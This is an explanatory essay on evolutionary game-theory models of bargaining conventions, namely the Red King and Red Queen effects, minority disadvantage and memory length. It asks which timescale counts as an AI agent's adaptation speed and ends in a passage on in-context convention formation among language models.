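# Which timescale counts as AI adaptation speed when humans and AI agents form bargaining conventions

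## How learning speed affects who gets the larger share

A bargaining convention is a stable pattern in how two groups divide something of value. For example, landowners and sharecroppers have one when both sides take a certain split of the harvest for granted. Nobody gains by departing from the pattern alone, so it tends to last even when one side gets far more than the other. Since the 1990s, economists, biologists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how two populations arrive at such conventions by learning from experience. In these models, the split depends partly on how quickly each population adapts to the other. The larger share tends to go to the slower population in some cases and to the faster one in others.

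This is awkward to apply to AI agents, meaning programs built on language models that act on somebody's behalf, for instance by negotiating a price. Such an agent can revise its offer within seconds of reading a reply, but the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds may stay fixed for months. Someone who haggles with it once would probably call it a fast learner, while someone who has had the same treatment from the same version since spring might well call it a slow one. The bargaining models give different predictions depending on which speed is used.

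### The Nash demand game

Most of this work uses the Nash demand game, in which two players simultaneously demand shares of a resource. If the demands total no more than the whole resource, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing or a low fallback payoff.

In principle a player could demand any amount. Modellers usually cut the choice down to Low, Medium and High, where Medium is half and Low and High together make up the whole. With ten units to divide and demands of 4, 5 and 6, the payoffs are as follows (the row player's comes first):

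| | Partner demands 4 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Demand 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Demand 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three pairs of demands are stable: 5 with 5, 6 with 4, and 4 with 6. Each pair uses up the whole resource, so a player who asks for more gets nothing and a player who asks for less gets less than they could have. A player does best by asking for whatever they expect the other to leave, such as 4 when they expect a demand of 6. Reasoning alone therefore can't determine which pair the players settle on, because that depends on their expectations. The models include learning to explain how those expectations form.

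### How a convention forms between groups

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a population of agents who each demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a resource. Agents remember the demands of their last few opponents and choose the best reply to them, though they occasionally pick at random. When all the agents look alike, the population usually settles on equal shares. It can also get stuck for a very long time in what the paper calls a fractious state, in which some agents demand 70 per cent, others demand 30 per cent, and the average agent collects only about a quarter of the resource per encounter.

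Unequal conventions can form between groups once the agents carry a visible tag, such as a light or dark colour, and keep separate records for each colour, even though the tag has no effect on abilities or payoffs. In one run with 50 agents of each colour, both groups shared equally among themselves after 225 periods, but when a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent took 70 and the light agent 30. Chance produced the first few lopsided encounters. After that, light agents expected high demands and gave way, dark agents expected them to give way, and each group's behaviour confirmed the other's expectation. Equal division is still more durable in the very long run, but the time to reach it grows exponentially with the length of the agents' memory and with their number, so an unequal convention can be permanent for practical purposes.

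Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, describes a Blue group in which 60 per cent demand 6 and a Green group in which 30 per cent do, while everyone else demands 4. If Blues meet only Greens, a Blue who demands 6 succeeds seven times in ten and earns 4.2 on average, more than the certain 4 from demanding 4. A Green who demands 6 succeeds only four times in ten and earns 2.4 on average, well below 4. High demands therefore spread among Blues and die out among Greens, and each change reinforces the other.

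This requires only three conditions, which O'Connor (2025) lists in the lecture slides *Dynamics of Inequity*: social categories, behaviour that depends on the partner's category, and learning. People and AI agents meet the first condition whenever the person can tell that the other party is a machine, or vice versa. Whether a given agent meets the other two depends on how it works.

### Two populations that adapt at different speeds

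Nothing so far favours either side, and in the tag model luck decides. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, asked what happens when one population adapts faster than the other. They had species in mind, such as ants that protect caterpillars in exchange for food: does the ant end up giving a little protection for a lot of food, or the reverse? Their game has only two strategies on each side. In the notation of Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, the payoffs are:

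| | Population 2 plays C (generous) | Population 2 plays D (selfish) |
|---|---|---|
| **Population 1 plays A (selfish)** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Population 1 plays B (generous)** | k, k | 1, 2 |

The two stable outcomes are A with C, which population 1 prefers, and B with D, which population 2 prefers. If both sides are selfish, they get nothing. If both are generous, each gets k, which can range from 0 to 2. When k is 1, the game is a Nash demand game in which two players divide three units and each can demand only 1 or 2.

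The populations change according to replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average payoff in its population. The slides on inequity give an example from the ten-unit game. If 20 per cent of a population demand 4, 50 per cent demand 5 and 30 per cent demand 6, the three demands earn 4, 3.5 and 1.2, and the average is 2.91. Demands of 4 and 5 therefore become more common, and demands of 6 become rarer. Biologists read these equations as natural selection, but they apply equally well to people who copy their more successful neighbours, and also to some forms of individual learning by trial and error.

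Let x be the share of population 1 that plays A, and y the share of population 2 that plays D. Both are shares of selfish players. The equations are:

dx/dt = m · x · (payoff to A − average payoff in population 1)

dy/dt = n · y · (payoff to D − average payoff in population 2)

The multipliers m and n are the speeds. If m doubles, population 1 moves twice as far per unit of time in response to the same difference in payoffs. Strategy A earns 2(1 − y), because it pays only against generous partners, and B earns k(1 − y) + y. Substituting these, and doing the same for population 2, gives:

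dx/dt = m · x(1 − x) · [(2 − k) − (3 − k)y]

dy/dt = n · y(1 − y) · [(2 − k) − (3 − k)x]

Each bracket changes sign at (2 − k)/(3 − k), a threshold that does not depend on the learning speeds. Selfish players do better than generous ones when the share of selfish players on the other side is below this threshold, and worse when it is above.

Given the starting shares, the equations determine where the process ends. The set of starting points that lead to a convention is its basin of attraction. If every starting point is equally likely, the probability of reaching a convention is the fraction of starting points in its basin. When m equals n, each basin contains exactly half of them.

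Bergstrom and Lachmann found that when two populations adapt at different speeds and k is above 1, the slower one has the larger basin for the convention it prefers, so it is more likely to reach that convention. This is the Red King effect. If k is below 1, the slower population has the smaller basin and the faster one has the advantage, which is a Red Queen effect. The Red Queen is the older idea, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. Biologists used it for arms races such as the one between hosts and parasites, where they expected speed to help.

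For example, when k = 1.5, the threshold is one third. If 60 per cent of each population is selfish at the start, a selfish player earns 0.8 on average and a generous one 1.2, so both populations begin to move towards generosity. Population 2, which learns faster, is the first to fall below one third selfish. Selfish players in population 1 then earn more than generous ones, so population 1, which has hardly moved, turns back towards selfishness. Population 1 ends up with 2 and population 2 with 1. If only 20 per cent of each population is selfish at the start, selfishness earns 1.6 and generosity 1.4, so both populations move towards selfishness. Population 2 again crosses the threshold first, but this time it gets the larger share.

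The faster side is the first to make whichever move currently has the higher payoff, and k affects how often that move is a concession. With k = 1.5, both selfish shares start above the threshold in four ninths of cases and below it in one ninth, so speed hurts more often than it helps. In the remaining four ninths, one side starts above the threshold and the other below, and speed makes no difference. With k = 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.6. Both shares then start above it in 16 per cent of cases and below it in 36 per cent, so the faster side has the advantage.

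O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, points out that the position of the threshold limits how far the boundary between the two basins can bend. With k = 1.5, the slower side's basin can grow from a half to no more than two thirds, however slow that side is. In these equations, a difference in speed shifts the odds, but the outcome still depends a good deal on the starting point.

The direction of the effect can also reverse when the game changes. Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, used the same payoffs with k = 1.5 and made one population eight times slower than the other. The slower population gained in two-player encounters. When groups of twenty interacted and generous players shared the burden of being generous, the faster population gained instead, because each player had much more reason to leave the generosity to others. Gao,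 Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that a large enough collective reward for cooperation could turn a Red Queen back into a Red King in such group games. Applying the result to a real negotiation therefore requires some knowledge of the payoffs.

### Why a quick learner concedes

People usually explain the Red King effect with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In a book chapter from the same year as their paper, Bergstrom and Lachmann describe slow evolution as tying a species' hands in much this way. The analogy is helpful as long as one remembers that it involves no foresight. In the equations, the fast side responds only to current payoffs, not to the fact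 that the slow side is stuck.

For the Nash demand game the same logic comes down to a bit of arithmetic. Suppose a group meets partners who have not settled on anything yet and demand Low, Medium and High equally often. There are ten units to divide. A Low demand always succeeds, a Medium demand succeeds two times in three, and a High demand one time in three. The expected payoffs depend on what Low is worth:

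| | Low | Medium | High | Best first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low is 4, High is 6** | 4 | 3.3 | 2 | Low |
| **Low is 2, High is 8** | 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Medium |

When Low is 4, a quick adapter concedes by demanding Low. Its partners, who are still mostly undecided, slowly learn to demand High against this group because that earns them 6 nearly every time. The quick adapter then has no reason to stop conceding, since 4 is the best it can get from someone who demands 6. When Low is 2, demanding Low is the worst of the three first replies, so the quick adapter stops doing it before its partners do. If either side ends up accommodating, it is more likely to be the partners.

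O'Connor's simulations mostly follow this pattern. Her agents remember past demands and reply to them. The slower-learning group did better when Low was 3, 4 or 4.5, and the faster group did better when Low was 1 or 2. The result for 3 does not quite fit the arithmetic, because Medium is then narrowly the best first reply (3.3, against 3 for Low and 2.3 for High). But Low still beats High, which probably matters more for how the unequal splits turn out. The faster group's advantage, the Red Queen effect, was also weaker than the slower group's. When Low is small, most runs end in equal shares, so either side has less to gain from learning quickly.

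Real bargainers rarely start out undecided, and this affects the outcome more than anything else in O'Connor's paper. If Low is 2 and 70 per cent of partners open with High, with the rest split evenly between Medium and Low, a Low demand still earns 2, while Medium earns 1.5 and High 1.2. The quick adapter therefore concedes. O'Connor tested something similar by having agents with no experience of the other group open with High some of the time. One group made up nine tenths of the population, and its members learned about the other group slowly because they seldom met it. With Low at 3, the larger group's chance of ending up with the High share rose from 20 per cent to about 85 per cent as aggressive openings became more common. With Low at 2, the advantage shifted from the fast learners to the slow ones, changing a Red Queen effect into a Red King effect.

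There is also reason to expect such openings in nature. Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) explains that a species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most individuals come from places where selfishness has worked for them. When the two species meet, both start out selfish, which favours the one that evolves more slowly.

Risk aversion also favours the slower-learning group, because risk-averse agents prefer a small certain share to a gamble on a larger one. The number of possible demands also matters. When O'Connor allowed nine demands, from 10 to 90 per cent, instead of three, the faster-learning group had a slight advantage, but the slower group had a clear advantage when she also made the agents risk-averse.

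### Does it happen among people?

Bergstrom and Lachmann use multipliers to make one species faster by assumption. Bruner showed how a difference in speed can arise between groups of people that differ only in size. Members of a small minority constantly meet majority members, who rarely meet them in return, so the minority has much more reason to adjust to the other side. With demands of 4, 5 and 6 and groups of equal size, nearly 60 per cent of his simulations ended in equal division between the groups, and the rest split evenly between the two unequal conventions. When one group made up 1 per cent of the population, about 62 per cent of runs ended with the minority demanding 4 and the majority 6, and fewer than 7 per cent ended with the minority demanding 6 and the majority 4.

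Aydin Mohseni, Hannah Rubin and Cailin O'Connor tested this with people playing for real money in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*. They ran 14 trials with 112 participants, placing two in the minority and six in the majority in each trial. Participants bargained only with the other group and could demand only 4 or 6. The experimenters left out the equal split because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to it. Minority members earned less on average, and the gap emerged as participants learned. The experiment was small and the game artificial, but the result is some evidence that the effect holds for human learning, which is much messier than the replicator equations.

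Unequal stakes can also make one group learn faster. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models senior and junior researchers who settle on a norm for the order of authors' names. When the senior partner is expected to contribute more, that partner loses more if the collaboration fails, so senior researchers adapt faster. Despite their higher status, they lose out by coming to accept a norm that secures the collaboration but gives up first-author credit they may have deserved.

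### What can change in an AI agent

Language models can also form conventions, at least with each other. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews experiments in which populations of models play a naming game and settle on shared names without central coordination. We need to know which parts of such a system can change before we can ask how fast it adapts to people.

A language model produces text in response to text. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to any input. Its context is the text it is processing at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and sometimes documents. A different context can change the model's behaviour greatly without changing its weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data or rewards, which changes the weights, usually before the model goes into use. A release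 is when a developer makes a new version available, often to replace the old one.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) gives an example of learning through the context alone. Language models played a coordination game, and before each move the researchers gave the model a text with the rules, the payoffs from recent rounds and the running score, but no instructions on how to use this history. If a model in this set-up changes its behaviour after a bad round, it does so because the text has changed, and without the text it would retain nothing from earlier rounds.

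An AI agent that bargains with people can therefore adapt on several timescales:

- within a conversation, over seconds or minutes, as offers and replies add to the context;
- between conversations, when software saves notes and puts them back into the context later, when the company that runs the agent edits its instructions, or when the developer keeps updating the weights from live use;
- from one version to the next, over weeks or months, through fine-tuning and new releases.

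People also adapt to the agent, and their speeds matter just as much because only the ratio of m to n affects the basins of attraction. An agent that changes twice a year is slow compared with a customer who adjusts within a week, but fast compared with a profession that takes a decade. Bergstrom and Lachmann's equations use one number for each population's speed, but they leave open which process that number should measure. Veller and colleagues raise the same problem in biology. They say that m and n have no clear biological interpretation and that a species can evolve quickly for several reasons.

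## What "speed" means inside the models

The multipliers m and n do not show whether a population is fast because it replaces its members often, tries out new behaviour often, or responds strongly to small differences in payoff. Veller and colleagues gave each its own parameter and found that some make no difference in the long run and others make a large one. Research on social groups adds two more sources of speed: how often members of one group meet members of the other, and how many past encounters they remember.

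### Four sources of speed

Replicator equations describe infinitely large populations with no element of chance. Veller and colleagues instead used finite populations that change through a Moran process. At each step, one member of one population reproduces, and its offspring replaces a member that dies. Every member is equally likely to die, but those with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. The offspring normally inherits its parent's strategy but occasionally switches to the other one. If the members are people, each step represents someone giving up a habit and copying a neighbour, usually a successful one.

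One population can outpace another in four respects:

- generation time (g), the average time between one generation and the next;
- mutation rate, the chance that an offspring switches strategy;
- selection strength (w), which determines how much payoffs affect reproduction;
- population size (N), because luck matters less in a large population.

A member with payoff p has fitness 1 + wp, where w is the strength of selection, and its chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness. With w at 0.05, a member that earns 2 is about 5 per cent more likely to reproduce than one that earns 1. With w at 0.5, it is 33 per cent more likely. Selection can be stronger on one side because that side has more at stake, as when a fox chases a rabbit and the rabbit could lose its life but the fox only a meal.

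These rules give the multiplier m a meaning. Leaving out mutations, the share x of population 1 that plays A changes on average at a rate proportional to:

(w/g) · x(1 − x) · (payoff to A − payoff to B) / (1 + w · average payoff)

When w is small, the divisor is close to 1, and this is the replicator equation with m equal to w/g. Doubling the selection strength then has the same average effect as halving the generation time. Population size doesn't affect the average, only how far a population deviates from it by chance.

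### The short run and the long run

The formula describes the short run, in which the populations move toward whichever convention their starting point favours. Over a much longer period, mutation and chance occasionally move them from one convention to the other, until the starting point no longer matters. The measure of success is then the share of time the populations spend in each convention.

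Veller and colleagues simulated both periods for the two-strategy game in which two generous players each get k. Most of their populations had 50 members. They made one side slower by a factor of ten in a single respect, and looked at the results after 50 generations and after 50,000. They also proved the long-run results for the case of very rare mutations. The table shows which side does better:

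| Source of speed | Small k, short run | Small k, long run | Large k, short run | Large k, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generation time | Faster side | No effect | Slower side | No effect |
| Higher mutation rate | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stronger selection | Faster side | Slower side | Slower side | Faster side |
| Larger population | Faster side | Slower side | Slower side | Faster side |

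The long-run results change direction at k = 1/(1 + w), which is just below 1 when selection is weak. In the short-run columns, which agree with Bergstrom and Lachmann, selection strength has the largest effect, probably because strong selection also reduces the role of chance.

Generation time and mutation rate stop mattering in the long run because they speed up movement between the conventions in both directions. To switch conventions, one population must first abandon a working strategy, and then one of them must adjust so that the strategies fit again. The population that mutates more often usually makes the adjustment that establishes a convention, but it also usually breaks it. If the populations have the same size and selection strength, the two effects cancel exactly.

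Selection strength doesn't cancel, because it determines how easily a population makes a change that lowers its own payoff. When k is large, conventions usually break because the side with the larger share becomes generous, which only lowers its payoff from 2 to k. A population under weak selection is more likely to make this change and so lose its advantage. When k is small, conventions usually break because the side with the smaller share becomes selfish and earns 0 instead of 1. Weak selection then helps a population, because it makes the population more likely to break a convention that gives it the smaller share.

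Small differences in selection strength can have large effects. In one example, Veller and colleagues gave both populations 100 members and a selection strength of 0.15, then raised the strength in population 1 to 0.16. The ratio of time spent in population 1's preferred convention to time spent in the other rose by 35 per cent when k was 1.5 and fell by 30 per cent when k was 0.8. Varying the relative mutation rates and generation times across ten orders of magnitude had a smaller effect.

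The long run may come too late for anybody to observe it. With about 50 members on each side, it took between 1,000 and 10,000 generations to arrive, and the wait grows exponentially with population size and selection strength. For example, if one member of a population of 100 switches to a strategy that earns 0 while everyone else earns 1, the chance that this strategy eventually takes over is about one in 8 million with w at 0.15. In a population of 1,000, it is less than one in 10^60. Large populations under strong selection therefore tend to reach one convention and stay there, so the short-run results are the relevant ones. The long run can still matter for small populations, and for large ones made up of many small, fairly separate groups.

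Veller and colleagues also simulated a game closer to ordinary haggling, in which each side can ask for any amount. Both sides started by asking for nothing and raised their demands in small steps. The faster side, whichever of the four reasons made it faster, had usually claimed more by the time the resource ran out. In the long run, again, only selection strength and population size made much difference, and both favoured the faster side when a player's payoff depended mostly on their own demand. Speed is more useful when both sides start low because the first to move then claims more instead of conceding.

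### How often two groups meet

Bruner's minority learns faster because it is smaller, and his version of the replicator equations shows how much faster. A strategy's payoff is an average over all the people its users meet. If the minority makes up a tenth of the population, nine tenths of its encounters are with the majority, while only one tenth of the majority's are with the minority. A given difference in payoff between two demands when dealing with the other group therefore affects the minority's average payoff nine times as much, and the minority drops the worse demand correspondingly faster.

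This ratio stays the same if people prefer their own group. With a minority of 20 per cent, the minority has 80 per cent of its encounters with the majority, and the majority has 20 per cent of its encounters with the minority. If in-group preference cuts both figures by a fifth, they fall to 64 and 16 per cent, still four to one. How accurately people recognise their partner's group matters much more. With a minority of 25 per cent, Bruner found that the disadvantage disappeared once people misjudged it more than about 5 per cent of the time, and equal splits became overwhelmingly likely. Presumably something similar would happen with AI agents that people often mistake for humans.

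To check whether the effect depends on the replicator equations, O'Connor simulated agents who give the best reply to the demands they remember. She used 10, 20 or 100 agents, with 50 to 90 per cent of them in the majority, and each agent could remember 2 to 20 encounters with each group. Agents began with no memories and picked their first demands at random. With 18 agents in one group and 2 in the other, a minority agent has met the majority about nine times by the time a majority agent has met the minority once.

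The size of the effect was the main surprise. The replicator equations limit how much a slow population can gain, but that limit did not apply to O'Connor's agents. With 20 agents, memories of 10 encounters and a Low demand of 4.5, a large enough majority was nearly certain to end up with the High share. Results were very similar when agents made random demands a tenth of the time.

Agreement between simulations is only moderate evidence about the world, because they share the same basic assumptions. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* provides some laboratory evidence, but *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* (2022) argues that the usual defences of these models are weak, including the appeal to empirical confirmation and the more modest claim that they show how discrimination could arise. I would be wary of treating any percentage from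 these models as a forecast.

### Why best-response dynamics remove the effect

Bruner also tried a rule called myopic best-response dynamics. In each period, a fixed fraction of each group reconsiders and switches to whichever demand does best against the current behaviour of others, without considering how anyone will react. Under this rule the minority has no advantage in speed, and its disadvantage in bargaining disappeared.

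Under this rule, payoffs determine which demand people switch to, but not how many switch. A slightly better demand attracts as many people as one that is twice as good. Minority members still have much more at stake in their encounters with the majority, but they don't switch any sooner because of it. If a tenth of each group reconsiders in every period, the two groups adapt equally fast.

Bruner points out that the effect would return if equal numbers from each group reconsidered, instead of equal fractions. With ten people from each side reconsidering per period, a minority of 100 could all reconsider within ten periods, while a majority of 900 would need ninety. O'Connor's agents also choose best replies, but her minority still does worse because each agent replies to its own experience, and minority agents gain experience of the other group faster. The effect therefore depends on whether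 one side revises its behaviour sooner, and a stronger response to payoffs is only one possible cause of that.

### Memory as a source of slowness

An agent with a long memory changes slowly because each new encounter is a small part of what it remembers. Suppose an agent is used to equal splits in the ten-unit game with demands of 4, 5 and 6. Demanding 4 becomes better than demanding 5 once more than a fifth of the demands it remembers are for 6. An agent that remembers four encounters switches to 4 after a single demand for 6, while one that remembers 24 switches after the fifth.

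H. Peyton Young showed in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) that this steadiness is an advantage. Agents in his model respond to a random sample of past demands and sometimes make mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, the populations spend more of their time in one convention, and the side with the smaller samples gets less in it. O'Connor regards this as a kind of Red King effect, because the steadier side, which takes larger samples, is less likely to react to the other side's mistakes.

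When agents can choose among finely graded demands, the convention in Young's model is close to the split that maximises a simple product, which Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario (2024), in *Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits*, write as follows (with different letters):

u(x)^a · u(1 − x)^b

Here x is one side's share, u is the utility of a share, and a and b are the two sides' sample sizes. If utility equals the amount received, each side's share is proportional to its sample size. For example, a side that samples 10 past encounters gets a quarter of the resource when the other side samples 30.

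Bilancini and colleagues found that this changes when only Low, Medium and High demands are possible. The side with the larger samples then gets High only if the unequal splits are fairly close to equal. Otherwise the equal split becomes the convention, because a very unequal one is fragile when the side with the small share has little to lose by trying for more. If one side's samples are twice as large and utility is again the amount received, their formulas give a dividing line at a Low demand of about 29 per cent. A Low demand of 3 out of 10 therefore favours the side with the larger samples, while a Low demand of 2 leads to equal shares.

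Memory can also vary within a group. In Young's model, the member with the shortest memory determines what the whole group gets. In *Communication Networks in Markets*, Gallo (2020) found similarly that when buyers and sellers hear about past deals through their contacts, the outcome depends on the least connected people. He reports that laboratory tests with networks of six participants supported the prediction that denser networks get their members better deals.

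An agent can gain an advantage from anticipating the other side as well as from steadiness. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, added agents who work out the other side's best reply and respond to that instead. This helped in some cases, but made no difference to the long-run outcome when all agents were equally well informed about the past.

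### Counterparts in an AI agent

These papers are about species and social groups, so matching their parameters to an AI agent takes some judgement. The closest counterparts are probably these:

| Parameter | Counterpart in an AI agent | Problem with the match |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier (m or n) | How often the agent's lasting behaviour changes, times how far it moves each time | Hides the difference between many small changes and a few large ones |
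| Generation time | The release cycle (the interval between one version and the next), or the interval between edits to notes or instructions | Many copies change at once |
| Mutation rate | How often the agent or its developer tries a different demand | Developers experiment on purpose, and a random variation in output has no lasting effect unless something records the result |
| Selection strength | How much bargaining results count in training, or in choosing which version to deploy | Developers have many other goals |
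| Population size | The number of agents that can change independently | Copies of one version don't add to it |
| Frequency of encounters | How much of the agent's training feedback comes from bargaining with the group in question | An encounter alone teaches a frozen model nothing lasting |
| Memory length | How many past encounters influence the next response, through stored notes or training data | Weights combine old data in ways that nobody can easily count |

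A frozen model is a deployed model whose weights do not change between releases.

### When every copy changes at once

In a Moran process, a population changes one member at a time. Some members are selfish, others are generous, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring. Copies of a frozen AI model don't compete like this, because they all have the same weights and a copy that strikes good deals leaves no more successors than one that strikes bad ones. At a release, the developer replaces them all with the same new version. Veller and colleagues note that their method can also handle populations replaced in a single step, but this still differs from a release, because each newcomer inherits its strategy from one parent and parents with higher payoffs have more offspring.

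The short-run results should still hold despite this difference. They require only that each side moves towards whichever demand currently yields more, and that one side moves sooner. Selection among individuals can produce this movement, and so can training a single model on the results of its negotiations. In the second case, x is the probability that the shared model makes the selfish demand, rather than the proportion of copies that make it.

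The adaptation rate is how far behaviour moves per unit of time in response to a given difference in payoffs. A new version of an agent might negotiate differently for reasons unrelated to bargaining, for instance because the developer wanted it to be more polite. An agent that changes every month without regard to its bargaining results has an adaptation rate of zero, even if its customers find it unpredictable.

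The results on memory also carry over fairly well, because they concern what agents learn from, not which agents reproduce. Young's agents already draw on a common record, much as a developer can train a model on conversations from many copies. Training on a large pool should make the AI side steadier. The AI side might also benefit from uniformity if the least steady member determines what a group gets, because some people give way more easily than others, while identical copies are equally steady. The results on encounters carry over only if an agent's encounters feed into its training or its notes. If they do, a thousand negotiations a day make the agent a faster learner than its customers. Otherwise, the negotiations have no lasting effect on it.

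The long-run results for selection strength and population size do not carry over to AI agents, because those results depend on how hard it is for a losing strategy to spread by luck from one member of the population to the next. A developer can give the losing strategy to every copy in one release, so the odds of one in 8 million do not apply. If people then have enough time to get used to the new behaviour, a single release can overturn a convention that would otherwise have lasted indefinitely.

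Counting versions instead of copies may make these results more applicable, since customers switch between rival products and so may select among them, but it reduces the AI population from millions to perhaps five. With a selection strength of 0.15, a strategy that earns 0 where the others earn 1 would take over such a population about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a strategy that makes no difference to payoffs. Selection would hardly protect the population from mistakes. Veller and colleagues proved the direction of the population-size effect only for sufficiently large populations, so it would be rash to infer which side wins from the AI population being this small.

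Part of the long-run result may still hold if speed means generation time. More frequent releases give a developer more chances to reach a favourable convention, but also more chances to leave one by accident. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel exactly, because that would require both sides to respond to payoffs in the same way.

Updating every copy together also makes it easier to stay slow. Veller and colleagues point out that slowness can be a public good, because a whole population may gain from adapting slowly even though each member gains from adapting quickly. A customer who refuses a bad offer to help establish a better convention bears the loss alone, while most of the benefit goes to other customers. A developer can make every copy of an agent hold firm and collect the benefit from all of them.

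### How often and how far

A population can adapt quickly by updating often or by making large updates. O'Connor's replicator simulations use the first meaning, where the multiplier is the number of updates the faster population makes per step. Selection strength in the Moran process is closer to the second. In the replicator equations, only the product of update frequency and update size matters, because every step is infinitely small. AI releases are large and discrete, so whether speed comes from frequent updates or large ones can determine who gets the larger share.

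Take again the game with k = 1.5, a threshold of one third and 60 per cent of each side selfish at the start. People adapt continuously with a multiplier of 1. One developer moves its agent 10 percentage points towards the better-paying strategy after every unit of time. Another waits for four units and then moves it by 40 points, so both agents have the same average speed. The table shows the percentage of selfish demands on each side, just after any update:

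| Time | Small updates: AI | Small updates: people | One large update: AI | One large update: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 44 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 41 | 60 | 31 |
| 4 | 20 | 43 | 100 | 23 |
| Eventually | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With small updates, the agent begins to concede while most people are still holding out. By the fourth unit of time, people have noticed and are becoming more selfish, and they end up with the larger share. An agent that instead gets one large update doesn't change at first, so people keep conceding, and the fraction still holding out falls below one third shortly before the release. Selfishness now gives the agent a higher payoff, and the update makes it fully selfish. If the same release had come after two units of time, it would have moved the agent toward conceding.

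Large updates can also prevent a convention from forming. If two selfish sides switch completely at the same moment, both become generous. At the next update, being selfish gives each a higher payoff, so both switch back. Such cycles don't occur in this game under the replicator equations because neither side ever takes a large step.

We therefore can't tell from the release cycle alone whether an agent is fast or slow. That also depends on how far people adjust between updates, and they adjust mainly through encounters. A useful measure is encounters per update, the number of times a typical person deals with an AI system between two changes in its lasting behaviour. Someone selling a house might deal with a buyer's agent twice before a new version replaces it, while a shopkeeper who orders stock from an automated wholesaler every morning might deal with the same version a hundred times.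 For the shopkeeper, the wholesaler's agent is effectively fixed, even if both agents run on the same model.

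## Adaptation within a conversation

The shopkeeper's wholesaler may use the same version of its agent for a hundred mornings, but the agent's offers can still change during each morning's haggling. This is in-context adaptation, a change in behaviour caused by the text of the current conversation while the weights stay the same. It is the fastest way an AI agent adapts, and probably the one people notice most. Experiments show that a single encounter can change what a model does next, but most of them use tasks in which both sides want the same outcome.

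### How a fixed model changes its behaviour

A language model starts from the whole text of the conversation each time it replies. For an agent that bargains over ten units, this works as follows:

1. The software around the model assembles a text containing the agent's instructions, the rules, the offers so far and what each side earned.
2. From this text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
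3. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.
4. The partner's answer goes into the text as well, and the next reply starts from the longer version.

The probability that the agent demands d is P(d | h, W), where h is the text so far and W is the weights. An agent might demand 6 with probability 0.8 at the start and 0.1 after two refusals. The refusals add a few lines to h but don't change W.

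In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) gave each agent a plain list of its recent encounters, followed by its score and the available options. For each encounter, the list showed the agent's choice, its partner's choice and whether the two matched.

Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, compared agents with and without a record of earlier choices. Ten copies of a model played a naming game, in which paired agents each choose a label and succeed if the labels match. Across five models, none of the 45 runs without the record ended in agreement, although the agents could still see their scores. When the agents could see the last three or ten encounters, all 90 runs reached full agreement at least briefly.

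When a conversation ends, the agent loses its record of the exchange unless software saves some of it. Otherwise, the agent starts the next conversation with the same weights and an empty history, while the person remembers what happened.

The form of the record also affects how agents adapt. In the 2026 study *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents played a repeated market game in which the price depended on the sum of everyone's choices. They learned to cooperate when they could see each other's choices, but behaved somewhat erratically when they saw only the sum, even though nothing else affected their payoffs.

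### One failure can be enough

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured how a model's next choice depends on its record of past encounters. In one version of the naming game, agents running on Llama-3.1-70B chose between the names Q and M. With an empty record, they picked each name about half the time. After one successful encounter, an agent repeated its choice 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one failure it switched 97.3 per cent of the time.

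An earlier success did little to slow adaptation. An agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner who chose M switched to M with 94 per cent probability. In the reverse case, it switched to Q with 84 per cent probability. The two partners had chosen different names, so a learner that weighted both encounters equally would have had no reason to prefer either name, but the model gave more weight to the latest encounter.

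Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their agents' choices with two standard learning rules. Under fictitious play, an agent works out how often its partners have made each choice and chooses the best response. Under reinforcement learning, it favours the choices that have brought it the highest rewards. Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length. It is close to the rule used in the bargaining simulations of O'Connor and of Axtell and his colleagues, so those models may describe in-context adaptation fairly well. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini made the same choice in about 95 per cent of 240 sampled situations.

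### How quickly populations of models agree

Ashery and colleagues also had populations of 24 agents choose among ten names, with each agent shown a text record of its last five encounters. Three of the four models settled on a shared name by the fifteenth population-wide round, while Llama-2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds.

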